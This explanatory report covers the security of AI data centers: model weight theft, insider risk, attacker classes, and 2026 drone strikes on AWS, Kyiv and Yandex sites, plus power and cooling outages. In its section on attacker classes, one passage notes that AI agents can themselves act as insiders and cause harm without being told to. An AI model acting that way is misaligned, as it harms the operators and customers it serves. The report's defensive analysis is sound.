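# Securing AI data centers: physical attack, insiders, sabotage, cyber intrusion and attacks on models

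## What has to be protected in an AI data center, and from whom?

An AI data center is a building or campus full of computers that train AI models and run trained models to answer requests (inference). Companies have used data centers for decades to host websites, email and business records. AI data centers take much of their design from supercomputers, and the largest link tens of thousands of specialised chips into what is in effect one machine. Securing an AI data center means securing the whole AI technology stack, which is everything the service depends on, from the electricity supply to the people who hold the passwords.

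### The layers of the stack

The lowest layer is the site, which includes the land and its fence, the buildings, the substation that brings in power and the fiber routes that carry data. Inside, switchgear and backup supplies distribute electricity, and chillers and pumps remove heat from the chips. Operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical equipment, runs this machinery and often the door locks. A trade-press article, Security On Screen's *When the Cloud Becomes a Physical Target*, says the next major incident may well begin at a substation or in a cooling system.

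The most important chips are accelerators, processors that perform many simple calculations in parallel. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known type. Every server also contains firmware, low-level software that is built into the hardware and runs before and beneath the operating system. Some firmware runs on the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that lets administrators restart or update the server remotely, even when the server is switched off.

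Cluster software makes thousands of servers work as one system. It includes drivers for the accelerators, libraries such as PyTorch that engineers use to write models, and schedulers that assign jobs to machines.

The data and the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, sit above the software. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. The research organisation RAND's study *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) focuses on them. They are a target because training a model costs far more than running a stolen one. GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023, reportedly cost $78 million and nearly $200 million to train. A thief with the finished weights avoids that expense and needs only the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens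 (a token is a word or a piece of one).

Besides weights, developers hold algorithmic insights worth stealing: the methods and know-how that make AI systems better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. A company can keep its weight files on a few guarded servers, but insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and an engineer can reveal one in conversation.

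That leaves the staff: researchers, system administrators, electricians, guards and contractors. Among them they have access to every other layer.

### Four zones, and what lies outside them

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) covers the computing part of the stack and is a draft that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in July 2026 as SP 800-239. It divides an AI data center into four zones, a scheme adapted from NIST's earlier work on supercomputers.

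The computing zone holds the accelerators and the fast links between them. Its servers prepare training data, train models and run them. The data storage zone holds raw data, prepared datasets and saved copies of models, mostly in cheap bulk storage supplemented by faster tiers.

The access zone is the way in from outside. Users and administrators log in through it, dedicated transfer machines bring in datasets, and an AI gateway receives customers' requests and passes them to the right servers. In the management zone, administrators schedule jobs, control user identities, configure machines and watch the logs. The BMCs connect to this zone over a separate network, so an intruder who takes over the zone may be able to reach servers without going through their operating systems.

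Guo and Tomlinson limit their draft to this computing environment and leave the site perimeter, the building, the OT, the supply chain and the personnel to a separate effort. That boundary is convenient for dividing up work, but attackers have no reason to respect it. The draft itself lists threats that involve the excluded areas, including tampered components, disloyal employees, and attacks on power and cooling that bring down the service.

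### How it differs from an ordinary data center

An AI data center has to work as a single engine, while an ordinary one can be a collection of independent servers, according to an article in the trade publication SecurityWeek on a study by Lava Labs. If one web server fails, the others keep running. In a large training run, however, the accelerators must exchange results repeatedly, and Guo and Tomlinson warn that one failed machine can set off a cascade that halts weeks of work. At this density, hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly. Operators therefore save checkpoints, snapshots from which they can restart the run, and each checkpoint contains another copy of the weights.

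The internal network is unusual as well. Direct links join the accelerators within a rack, and high-speed networks between racks let one machine read or write another's memory without involving the other machine's operating system. This design keeps thousands of chips in step, but it also means that security software running inside an operating system may detect little of the traffic. Some developers now train one model across several data centers, which extends this internal network over long-distance fiber and gives an attacker new places to intercept traffic.

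A third difference is that a language model's weights have to stay in memory while it runs. A bank can keep most of its records encrypted on disk and fetch the few it needs, but a model uses its weights to produce each token. The weights are therefore held in high-bandwidth memory, fast memory packaged with the accelerator, where disk encryption doesn't protect them. Protecting them there requires confidential computing, hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory and shielded from the machine's operator.

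The gateway also needs protection, because a commercial AI service accepts long, free-form text from the public and passes it to its most expensive asset, while supercomputers mostly serve known researchers. Older access rules, which check whether a given user may open a given record, are poorly suited to such requests. Customers may also share the hardware. SecurityWeek reports that Lava Labs found systems designed for trusted operators now running valuable work for unrelated customers. Guo and Tomlinson describe the result as a three-way trust problem: users want their data private, model owners want their weights safe from the operator, and the operator has to guard against malicious code from either.

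New America, a US think tank, complained in its 2025 report *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* that governments had treated AI data centers like ordinary ones and made no separate effort to secure them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* examines the most widely used security standards for assumptions about architecture and visibility that do not hold at a site built to train frontier models.

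### Secrecy, correctness and availability

An attacker can deprive a system's owner of three things: secrecy, correctness and availability. Security specialists usually call the first two confidentiality and integrity.

Loss of secrecy means that the wrong people obtain information. RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time as having leaked irretrievably by early 2024, citing press reports on models from Meta and the French company Mistral. The owner of a leaked model still has it and can go on selling access to it, but has permanently lost control over who else runs it.

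Loss of correctness means that the system keeps running but produces wrong results. Researchers have shown that an attacker can badly damage a model's accuracy by disturbing a GPU's memory so that stored values change. Correctness can also fail without an attacker. Some defective chips pass factory testing and occasionally return a wrong result without an error message, a fault that engineers call silent data corruption. An operator who finds wrong numbers in a training run therefore has to work out whether an attacker or a defective chip caused them.

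Loss of availability means the service stops. An attacker can flood a model with requests written to use as much computation as possible, until legitimate customers get slow answers or none. Cutting the power or cooling is a more direct way to stop the service.

These goals conflict. The best way to keep weights secret would be to disconnect the machines that hold them, but a commercial model makes money by being online at all hours. RAND counts this among the main constraints on protecting it.

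### One model, from data to answer

If a model had one trillion weights and each took two bytes to store, the weights would fill two terabytes, which is consistent with RAND's observation that leading models had reached terabytes by 2024.

The work begins with text, images and code that the developer collects from the public web or buys. This material enters through the access zone and goes into storage. Data engineers, storage administrators and outside suppliers can all alter what the model will learn from, but there is no model to steal because no weights exist yet. At this stage, only the storage system, its incoming link, and their power and cooling need to run.

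Servers in the computing zone then convert the material into tokens. A researcher submits a training job, and the scheduler assigns it several thousand accelerators. The weights start as random numbers spread across the accelerators' memory. At each step, the chips process a batch of data, calculate how every weight should change, and share the results over the internal network. At intervals the system writes a checkpoint to storage, and from then on the weights are in two zones. Researchers can reach them through their jobs, and cluster and storage administrators can reach them through their privileges. Anyone who controls the firmware can potentially reach them too. This stage is the most demanding on the equipment, because power, chillers, pumps, network, scheduler and storage all have to work together for weeks.

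When training ends, one checkpoint becomes the finished model. Guo and Tomlinson want a person to approve its public release, so that nobody releases a wrong or altered version by accident. The operator then copies the weights to the servers that will handle customers' requests, perhaps at several sites. If each accelerator has 200 gigabytes of memory, a single working copy needs at least ten of them, and a busy service runs many copies. If the developer rents its servers, the administrators and repair technicians employed by the servers' owner also work close to the weights.

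When a customer sends a question, the gateway checks the customer's identity, filters the text and picks a group of servers. Their accelerators run through the weights once for each token of the answer, sometimes after the system fetches documents from an outside database. The gateway then returns the text and records the exchange. The customer never has access to the weights. The gateway, the network, one group of accelerators, and their power and cooling must all run for the few seconds this takes. A failed server matters less when answering questions than in training, since the gateway can send the next question to another copy of the model.

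A model's architecture is harder to guard than its weights, because far more people need to know how the model works than need to copy the weights. RAND points out that most uses of the weights do not require free access to read the whole file, so a developer can put a restricted interface in front of it. But many researchers and engineers need the details of the architecture every day, and one person can memorise them.

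### RAND's five classes of attacker

How much protection a data center needs depends on who might attack it. RAND sorts attacking operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and pairs each with a security level, SL1 to SL5, meant to stop it. Each definition describes the upper end of its class. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions unchanged in 2026.

| Class | People and skill | Time | Budget | Starting position | Typical actors |
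|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional security expertise | Days | $1,000 | Nothing in place | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks |
| OC2 | One broadly capable security professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Own hacking equipment | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees |
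| OC4 | 100 people skilled in hacking, human intelligence and physical operations | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, state legal cover and interception | Leading state-backed groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades | Top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The insider in OC3 is unlike the other attackers on this list. A disgruntled researcher has far less money and skill than a crime syndicate, but she already has the access that the syndicate would spend months trying to get. RAND groups the two because robust defence against either costs about the same, even though the measures overlap only in part. Each budget covers a single operation, but a state can reuse tools it already has for far less than they cost to develop. RAND expects the leading cyber powers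 to be capable of more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and reserves OC5 for a handful of operations.

According to RAND's announcement of the study, an amateur has less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a developer's machine-learning software, while one of the most capable states has more than an 80 percent chance. These figures are expert judgements, and they assume a single attempt against an average technology company with only basic protection. RAND drew on interviews with 32 specialists, who agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones. Most of them also thought the feasibility of AI-specific attacks was very uncertain.

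The scale has other limits. It ranks attackers by resources and does not account for what they want. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that STIX, a standard vocabulary for describing cyber threats, also records an attacker's type and role. The scale also assumes that attackers are human, with a fixed amount of skill per person. Guo and Tomlinson argue that AI tools already lower the skill an attacker needs, which would let an operation with an OC2 budget do more than it could in 2024. They add that AI agents, systems that take actions with tools over many steps, can themselves be insiders. In October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies gave that possibility its own category, publishing practices for incidents in which an AI system causes harm without anyone telling it to act, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent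 Goes Off-Script*.

RAND designed the classes around the theft of weights and set correctness and availability aside. Data center owners worry about more than theft, and the FBI has stepped up its contacts with them about physical as well as digital threats, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats*. A thief has to get in, find the weights and take terabytes of data out, preferably unnoticed. Someone who only wants to shut the site down doesn't have to do any of this, so a group that RAND would rank low as a thief could still be dangerous as a saboteur.

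## What have drones and missiles done to data centers?

In 2026 the armed forces of Iran, Russia and Ukraine attacked data centers from the air. Iran struck sites belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the Amazon business that rents computers and storage to other companies. Russia struck hosting companies and internet providers in Kyiv, and Ukraine struck the Russian technology company Yandex. In a Scientific American article relayed by the news agency Interfax-Ukraine, Doug Madory, an internet analyst at the security company Infoblox, called 2026 the first year such strikes became commonplace.

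Attackers have reason to exaggerate the damage from these attacks, and operators have reason to play it down to reassure customers. The most trustworthy statements are those an operator makes against its own interest, and AWS made several.

### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

AWS divides its cloud into regions, and each region into availability zones. A zone is one or more data centers, designed to keep running if the region's other zones fail. The UAE region had three zones.

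At about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time on 1 March, objects struck a data center in one of AWS's UAE zones and started a fire, according to AWS status posts copied by the outage-tracking service IsDown in *Increased Error Rates* (2026). *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, identifies the objects as Iranian Shahed drones. RUSI puts the strikes before sunrise, which fits the Pacific time but not the local time, 4:30 p.m.

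Firefighters cut the power to the building and its generators while they put out the fire. For the rest of that day, AWS described a power problem in a single zone and said that customers who had spread their applications across zones were unaffected. That was no longer true the next morning, local time, when a second UAE zone lost power. AWS named drones as the cause late on 2 March, US time. It said that drones had hit two UAE facilities directly and that another had landed near a facility in Bahrain and damaged it (Fortune, 2026).

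AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power and water damage from firefighting. An explosion breaks walls, roofs and nearby equipment. If a fire follows, the site can lose power even where the wiring is intact, because firefighters may switch off both the grid supply and the backup generators. Water can then ruin servers that the explosion did not damage. Smoke is another possible danger, since a building cooled with outside air may draw in soot from a nearby fire, but AWS's posts do not mention smoke.

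An attacker may be able to disable a data center without hitting its servers. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) points out that cooling units, diesel generators and gas turbines often stand in the open. It quotes Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who said that knocking out some of the chillers can take a site fully offline.

Kahn reports that the outage spread to banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region. Snowflake, a data company, warned customers in the UAE in its incident notice *AWS* that they might be unable to sign in, run queries or manage their data.

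Fars, an Iranian news agency, said Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site to find out how such centers supported US military and intelligence work. AWS would not comment on that claim. It said a drone had struck close to the facility, but that does not show whether Iran was aiming at it.

### Why a service can survive the loss of one zone but not two

AWS explained in its posts what went wrong. Its main storage service, S3, holds customers' files for a whole region and can withstand the total loss of one zone. When the first UAE zone failed, S3 kept working normally. When the second failed, error rates rose, and customers often could not store or retrieve files.

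A simplified example shows how this can happen, though it is not AWS's actual scheme. Suppose a storage system splits a file into two halves, A and B, adds them together to make a third piece, C, and stores each piece in a different zone. If the zone with A burns down, the system can recover A by subtracting B from C. If the zone with B fails as well, only C is left, and the system can't work out A and B from their sum alone. Nobody can read the file until one of the lost zones comes back. Keeping a full copy in every zone would avoid the problem, but it would take three times the space of the original file, compared with one and a half times for the split version.

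Many databases accept a change only when a majority of their copies confirm it, which stops two halves of a broken network from recording contradictory bank balances. If only one of three copies survives, it can't detect whether the others are destroyed or merely out of contact, so it rejects new changes even though its own data is intact.

In the UAE, AWS engineers changed S3's software so that it could work with what was left after the strikes, and by 3 March customers could store new files and read them back. To read many of their older files, they had to wait until AWS restored the damaged buildings.

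The third UAE zone kept running in March, but customers could not easily move there. After the first strike, extra demand in the two healthy zones made customers wait longer for new servers, and some functions that manage network addresses failed across the region. After the second zone failed, nobody could start a new server anywhere in the region. The web console and the command line, which customers use to control their servers, also broke down. Many other AWS services depend on S3 and DynamoDB, a database service, so they could not recover until those two did.

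Zones protect well against ordinary accidents. If each zone had a one in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day, and the failures were unrelated, two given zones would both fail on one day in a million. That calculation does not hold when a single attacker chooses the targets, because an attacker who can reach one zone can usually reach its neighbour. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event defeats several protections at once.

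### Bahrain, and the data AWS could not recover

AWS's Bahrain region was also disrupted, but more slowly. One zone lost power in March, and AWS urged customers to leave. On 24 March, w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026) relayed a Reuters report of a second disruption linked to drones, although AWS's public dashboard did not list a new event.

On 2 April Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced that they had struck an Oracle data center in Dubai and an Amazon one in Bahrain (bne IntelliNews, *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres*, 2026). Dubai's government denied the Oracle strike. Bahrain confirmed a hit on Batelco, an AWS partner (Tom's Hardware, *Iran says it has struck Oracle data center in Dubai*). An unnamed source told the Financial Times that Amazon's own operations had suffered damage (Pattanaik, *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre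 hit in Iran strike, reports say*, 2026). AWS later confirmed that it lost a second Bahrain zone in April, and with it the whole region.

In July, the Guards also claimed to have "attacked and destroyed" the central infrastructure of Amazon's data center in Bahrain. *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (w.media, 2026) noted that AWS's dashboard did not confirm the claim. The region had already been offline for about three months, so another strike would have interrupted little service.

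On 15 September AWS acknowledged that it could not recover some customers' data, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). The loss covers data that customers had kept only in the first zone to fail in the UAE or only in the Bahrain region. Customers whose only other copy was in a second zone of the same region may still recover their data in the UAE, but not in Bahrain. The Indian newspaper Mint describes the loss as data held at two facilities, which understates the Bahrain part.

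Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?* copies a status feed in which AWS said the damage in Bahrain went beyond what its multi-zone services could withstand. AWS said that most customers had moved out before the region failed. It did not say how many had not, or how much data they lost.

Some of those who stayed found that what they needed to recover their data was inside the damaged region. The database company MongoDB told customers in *Impaired Cluster Operations* that it could neither move their databases out of Bahrain nor restore them from backup there, and that data held only in Bahrain had no recovery option. A customer wrote on AWS's public forum, in *AWS Bahrain (me-south-1) Outage*, that the console still showed their servers and disks but every attempt to copy them failed. This is one person's account, but it agrees with MongoDB's.

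Kong, whose software connects companies' applications, restored part of its service on 2 March, the day the second UAE zone failed. Its engineers brought up a read-only version of its Middle East control system and were restoring the rest in another region, according to Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026). Customers could not yet change their settings, but their existing systems could connect again.

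### Kyiv in September

Russia damaged an important data center in Kyiv on 2 July. In late September it began a series of attacks on such sites, as the Kyiv Independent's *Russia's latest target* describes. After a drone attack on 23 September, Ukraine's Digital Transformation Ministry said about 100,000 households in and around the capital had internet problems.

The companies' reports show why damage to a few buildings affected so many homes. UTELS, an internet provider, said its core equipment was in a damaged data center that had no power. Crazy Network, another provider, reported damage to a central exchange, where networks pass traffic to one another. Its customers in two other regions also lost internet and telephone service. The hosting company MiroHost said the attack had destroyed the data center that housed its equipment in Ukraine, and CityHost lost equipment it had stored in a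 Kyiv data center. The next day, Etherlink lost its main network node and had to move the core of its network.

Russia's Defence Ministry said it had struck two of the Kyiv centers, New-Telco and United DC, and alleged that they served Ukraine's Defence Ministry and security agencies. Nobody has independently verified those allegations, and Ukraine's foreign minister called the sites civilian. Whether such a building is a lawful target depends partly on what it does for the military.

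On 25 September a drone hit premises of Datagroup, one of Ukraine's largest telecommunications companies, and killed four people. 444's *Internetszolgáltatók és adatközpontok elleni támadásokkal próbálják megbénítani Ukrajna digitális gazdaságát az oroszok* (2026), a Hungarian-language report based on a Guardian article, describes the site as the company's offices. Tom's Hardware's *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation*, citing the BBC, instead describes it as a data center in a business district. Russia said that Ukrainian military intelligence used the site.

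Ukraine's internet proved hard to bring down nationwide because it is spread across many companies and places. Anatolii Frolenkov, a representative of the Ukrainian internet exchange 1-IX, told the Kyiv Independent that knocking out access across the country would be extremely difficult. He also said many providers still lack enough backup equipment because duplicating it is expensive.

### Yandex in October

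Ukrainian drones hit three of Yandex's five data centers in Russia within four days. Yandex runs Russia's dominant search engine, along with taxi, delivery and payment services and a cloud business that had more than 64,000 corporate customers in mid-2026, according to the news site Infobae.

The first attack hit the center at Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, early on 8 October. The center caught fire, and Yandex shut down the whole site. On 9 October drones damaged part of the center at Kaluga, southwest of the capital. A third attack, over the following weekend, shut down the center in the Vladimir region. These dates come from Infobae. UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers* reverses the order of the first two attacks but lists the same sites. Yandex confirmed damage to its infrastructure and warned users of disruption.

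Businesses that rented computers from Yandex also had outages. The pizza chain Dodo lost its website and app, and customers could not buy food in its restaurants. Digital banks, supermarkets and an airport's website had trouble, and the outages extended to Kazakhstan and Armenia. A source who knows Yandex's systems told the Russian outlet The Bell that the company could lose one data center without critical consequences, that losing two would cause serious problems, and that losing three could endanger its core services. AWS's experience in the Gulf was similar, though Yandex had more sites.

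The strikes matter to AI because Yandex trained its models on three supercomputers at these sites: Chervonenkis and Lyapunov at Sasovo, and Galushkin at Vladimir. They use Nvidia A100 chips, which sanctions make hard for Russia to replace. All three machines may be out of service, according to the independent Russian outlet T-Invariant, as cited by UA.News. Yandex has not disclosed their condition.

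This evidence does not establish claims that Ukraine disabled the supercomputers for years. A fire that shuts a site may destroy a supercomputer or leave it intact but without power or cooling. The most specific estimate is from an unnamed source, who told the newspaper Kommersant that replacing the damaged equipment could take up to six months. One specialist told T-Invariant that restoring such machines could be extremely difficult because chips and other parts are scarce worldwide, but that is a judgement about replacement, not a report of what burned. Oleg Shakirov, a cyber policy researcher, said that nobody really knows how great the damage is, but that it is probably considerable because two of the centers were still switched off. His remarks appeared in mid-October in mitk.am's Armenian-language article *Ինչու են տվյալների կենտրոնների վրա Ուկրաինայի կողմից հարվածները իրական խնդիր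 Ռուսաստանի* (2026).

Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, claimed that the strikes had reduced the activity of Russian disinformation accounts. Infobae reports that researchers consulted by the BBC found no evidence of this. Zelensky's office later said he had meant the general mood on social media.

On 14 October Ukrainian drones attacked a large data center in the Saratov region belonging to Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank. A senior executive said the strike did not affect operations. According to UA.News' *The NYT reported on a new front in the economic war*, the New York Times described a Sberbank center that was still under construction. If that is the same site, the executive's statement is easy to believe, because an unfinished data center runs few services.

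Yandex's customers are unlikely to be compensated. After the attacks, the company added a clause to its user agreement releasing it from liability for drone strikes. Yandex says the law already provides for such terms and that many of its services had them before. Customers therefore have to arrange and pay for their own protection against losing the provider.

### Copies in another country

MiroHost is the best example of a company that prepared for an attack. The attack of 23 September wrecked its Kyiv data center but affected only about one customer in twenty, because the company had already reserved capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. Its staff were in a shelter elsewhere. Oleksandr Olshansky, who runs the company, said it had in effect doubled its computing capacity to prepare.

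He also said that 90 to 95 percent of customers were using infrastructure outside Ukraine and noticed nothing, according to the Kyiv Independent. Most of them therefore probably did not need their services moved that day. Running services abroad in advance is more dependable than planning to move them after the first strike, when the control systems may be failing and every other customer is trying to move too. Both figures for the damage appear to come from the company, and neither shows how long the remaining customers were without service.

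Few companies follow MiroHost's example. Cloud providers already let customers spread their work across distant regions, but many decline because of the extra cost and technical complexity, Madory told Scientific American. A cheaper option is to keep only the data abroad and rent computers there after a disaster. The data survives, but the service is down for hours or days.

Customers who want a copy of their data abroad also have to transfer it there. Kahn notes that 17 submarine cables through the Red Sea carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa, and that fighting in March threatened both that route and the Strait of Hormuz. Customers who had sent their copies abroad before the war did not have to rely on those cables to transfer them during the fighting.

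Backups at other sites protect AI developers only partly. A finished model is easy to protect against loss, since a few terabytes of weights fit on ordinary storage in another country, and servers there can answer customers' questions. Checkpoints can be copied abroad too, but any stored beside the accelerators may burn with them. Each extra copy also gives thieves another target. Developers cannot afford a spare training cluster, and Mint notes that smaller facilities close to users can take over some processing but cannot replace the large clusters that train advanced models. A developer in Yandex's position might therefore keep every checkpoint and still have nowhere to continue training.

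### Laws that keep data at home

Data-localisation laws require companies to store certain information inside a country, so that its own courts can reach the information and foreign courts can't. In a war, these laws can confine every copy to the area under attack.

In posts from March, AWS told customers to move to regions in the United States, Europe or Asia Pacific, as their "data residency requirements" allowed. A company that had to keep its data in the UAE could not follow that advice. It could spread the data over AWS's three zones in the country, but by September AWS counted all three as affected.

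Russia's strict localisation rules limit the use of servers abroad, Mint reports, while Ukrainian providers have backed up their data in the European Union. Infobae reports that pro-Kremlin military bloggers blamed the 2019 "sovereign internet" law for making it harder for companies such as Yandex to build backups outside the country. The bloggers' remarks are weak evidence about the law, and they come through a translator on social media. Ukraine's government has taken the opposite approach, and AWS stores more than 15,000 terabytes of data for over 60 of its public bodies.

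Localisation explains only part of Yandex's trouble, because Russia is large enough for the company to keep a second copy of its data thousands of kilometres from the front and still comply with localisation rules. Yandex's two remaining large centers are both in the Moscow region, in Mytishchi and Ivanteyevka. An expert told T-Invariant that the company had built its centers in peacetime without accounting for present threats. Small countries do not have the option of distance. All of Bahrain lies within range of the same drones, so a rule that kept data there would leave a company with no safe place for its second copy.

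A government could allow encrypted copies of data to be stored abroad while keeping the keys at home. That would keep the data secret, but the foreign host could still refuse to return it in a dispute. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on whom a country trusts, and a state under sanctions has fewer places to store copies.

### Protecting the building

Most security standards for data centers concern people who try to get in, but fences, guards and cameras do little against an aircraft. Connor Martin, a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, told Scientific American that protecting against drones and missiles is an entirely different problem, and that the industry has to start working on it.

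The cheapest measures are physical. Peter Judge, an analyst at the Uptime Institute, which studies data-center reliability, suggests screens around exposed equipment such as generators and ventilation units. These make the most sense against near misses. The first damage in Bahrain came from a drone that landed close to the facility, and a screen might stop some fragments from such a strike before they reach a cooling unit. Judge also proposes overhead nets or screens, mainly to hinder reconnaissance from the air. Nobody has published a test of either measure on a working data center under attack, and Olshansky doubts that physical protection in a war zone is feasible. He says no fire-suppression system can cope with a direct hit from a bomb, missile or drone.

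Radar, cameras and radio sensors can together detect approaching drones. Radio sensors pick up the signals between a drone and its pilot, but some newer drones send none, so an operator has to detect those with radar and cameras. Even a good warning mostly saves people, who can go to a shelter while the servers stay in place.

An operator that detects a drone may also have no legal way to stop it. Aviation law usually forbids companies to jam drones or shoot them down without official permission, according to the Scientific American article. Jamming, which drowns out a drone's radio signals with stronger noise, is also useless against a drone that doesn't rely on a radio link. Dnes.bg's *От Донбас до Персийския залив* relays in Bulgarian an opinion piece by Henry Rogers of the Middle East Policy Council, who argues that US rules could seriously hamper the defence of American data centers.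 He also worries that the most important US sites stand close together in places such as Northern Virginia and Dallas, which makes a coordinated attack easier. His forecast that drone warfare will one day reach the United States is speculation, but the sites are already clustered, and planners can change that only slowly.

Permission to jam or shoot would matter most against a few cheap drones. Stopping missiles requires military air defence, and Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, has said that data centers in the Middle East might need it, according to Kahn. But interceptors are in short supply. In September Kyiv had critically few Patriot missiles left to defend against ballistic and cruise missiles, 444 reports. In such a shortage, a government that assigns interceptors to a data center has fewer left for power stations and residential districts. After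 the October strikes, Russia's digital minister said that his ministry was working with the Defence Ministry to better protect the country's other data centers.

New sites can be built to be harder to destroy. The UAE is revising its plans for a major AI data-center project and is considering dispersed facilities, underground construction and blast-resistant buildings, according to a Reuters report published by The Times of Israel as *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Olshansky regards deep underground sites as unrealistic, and Mint mentions substantial technical and commercial barriers. A buried server hall would still need cooling, power and fiber, so some of its equipment would probably remain exposed on the surface.

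Spreading computing across several sites protects inference better than training. If drones destroy one inference site, the others can share its work, but a training run spread over several sites stops until engineers restart it on the remaining ones.

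## How can damage to power, cooling or the site stop a data center?

A data center can lose power or cooling without a drone or missile strike. In 2025, a battery fire in South Korea and a mistake with cooling towers in Illinois each caused a major outage. Neither involved an attacker, but both indicate that a saboteur or hacker could cause a major outage without touching a server.

### From the grid to the rack

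Electricity reaches a large site over high-voltage lines. Transformers in a substation lower the voltage, and switchgear, a set of switches and circuit breakers, divides the supply among the buildings. Inside each building, the current passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which contains batteries and the electronics that charge and discharge them. Distribution units then carry it to the racks.

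If the grid fails, the batteries take over at once. They have to last until the generators have started and a transfer switch has connected them to the building. A 10 kilowatt-hour battery can run a rack that draws 120 kilowatts for five minutes. Generators can run for days if the site has fuel.

Any of these parts can be a single point of failure, whose loss stops everything that depends on it. Two incoming power lines give little protection if both end at the same substation, and two generators are useless if the transfer switch they share jams. Operators therefore buy spares. If a site needs N units, N+1 means one spare and 2N means a complete second set. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), a US think-tank report, says a fully fault-tolerant site needs at least 2N, including the AI hardware.

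Spares also have to be independent of one another, which is hard to verify in advance. Engineers at Brookhaven National Laboratory (2025), a US research center, traced an outage to one failed inverter, the part of a UPS that turns battery current into alternating current. The failure stopped all three sets of chillers and water pumps, and the data center overheated. The diesel generators started, but the UPS did not switch over to them. When the engineers presented the incident, they could not yet explain either failure.

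A data center's substation may belong to a utility and stand outside the operator's fence. Bloomberg Government reports that some operators now build their own. Utilities have too many sites to guard them all. Ukraine, for example, has 115 to 120 high-voltage substations and more than 3,000 smaller transformers to protect, according to an energy researcher in Reuters' *Russian drones swarm smaller Ukrainian power stations, data shows* (2026).

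A data center can also endanger the grid. The American Security Project warns that an attacker who controlled a data center's job scheduler could start or stop work on thousands of chips at once, making demand jump or fall by more than 100 megawatts. There is no public record of such an attack, but data centers have unexpectedly disconnected from the eastern US and Texas grids, and grid planners have had to change how they model such large users.

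### From the chip to the outside air

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. In a liquid-cooled rack, coolant runs through a cold plate, a metal block with narrow channels that sits against the chip. Pumps move the warmed liquid to a heat exchanger, which passes the heat to the building's own water loop. Large refrigeration machines called chillers cool that loop, often releasing the heat outdoors through cooling towers. The towers evaporate water, so cooling can also depend on the local water supply. A large site can draw up to 5 million gallons (19 million litres) a day.

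A blocked channel affects one chip, while a failed pump or heat exchanger can affect a row of racks. A burst main pipe or a wrong command to the chillers can stop a whole hall.

Operators have little time to react when cooling fails. Suppose a rack gives off 120 kilowatts into a cooling loop that holds 100 kilograms of water, and the chillers fail while the pumps keep running. Warming one kilogram of water by 1 °C takes about 4,186 joules, so warming all of it by 20 °C takes 100 × 4,186 × 20, or about 8.4 million joules. The rack gives off 120,000 joules a second, so the water warms by 20 °C in about 70 seconds.

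This calculation assumes that all the heat stays in the water and that the water mixes evenly. In practice, the pipes and metal parts absorb some heat, which slows the warming. If the pumps stop as well, the water no longer mixes, and the chips heat only the water next to them. If the cold plates held 5 of the 100 kilograms of water, that water would warm by 20 °C in three and a half seconds.

Chips automatically throttle near their temperature limit, slowing down to use less power. Throttling to half power would stretch the 70 seconds to 140, but the water would still get warmer. If the temperature keeps rising, the servers switch off and almost all the heating stops. A loss of cooling is therefore more likely to interrupt computing than to ruin the hardware, as long as the sensors and cut-offs work. Some of these protections depend on the servers' management controllers, which an attacker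 may also target.

Throttling harms training more than inference. The accelerators in a training run work in step, so one rack at half speed can hold back all the others.

Operators could extend the 70 seconds to almost 13 minutes by adding a tank with another 1,000 kilograms of water per rack, at the same starting temperature. The pumps would need battery power too, because if the UPS ran only the servers, the chips would keep producing heat with nothing to cool them.

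### The cooling failure that stopped CME

CME Group, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges, runs its markets from a data center in Aurora, Illinois, owned by CyrusOne. On 28 November 2025, trading across its markets, from gold to interest rates, stopped for more than 10 hours. The industry usually aims for 99.999 percent availability, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year, so the outage lasted longer than the total downtime allowed over a century.

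In a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025), CyrusOne said that staff and contractors had failed to follow the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather. The cooling system became overloaded. CME said that the first repair attempts made the problem worse and that several chillers eventually failed. The site never lost power, and neither company's statement mentions lost data.

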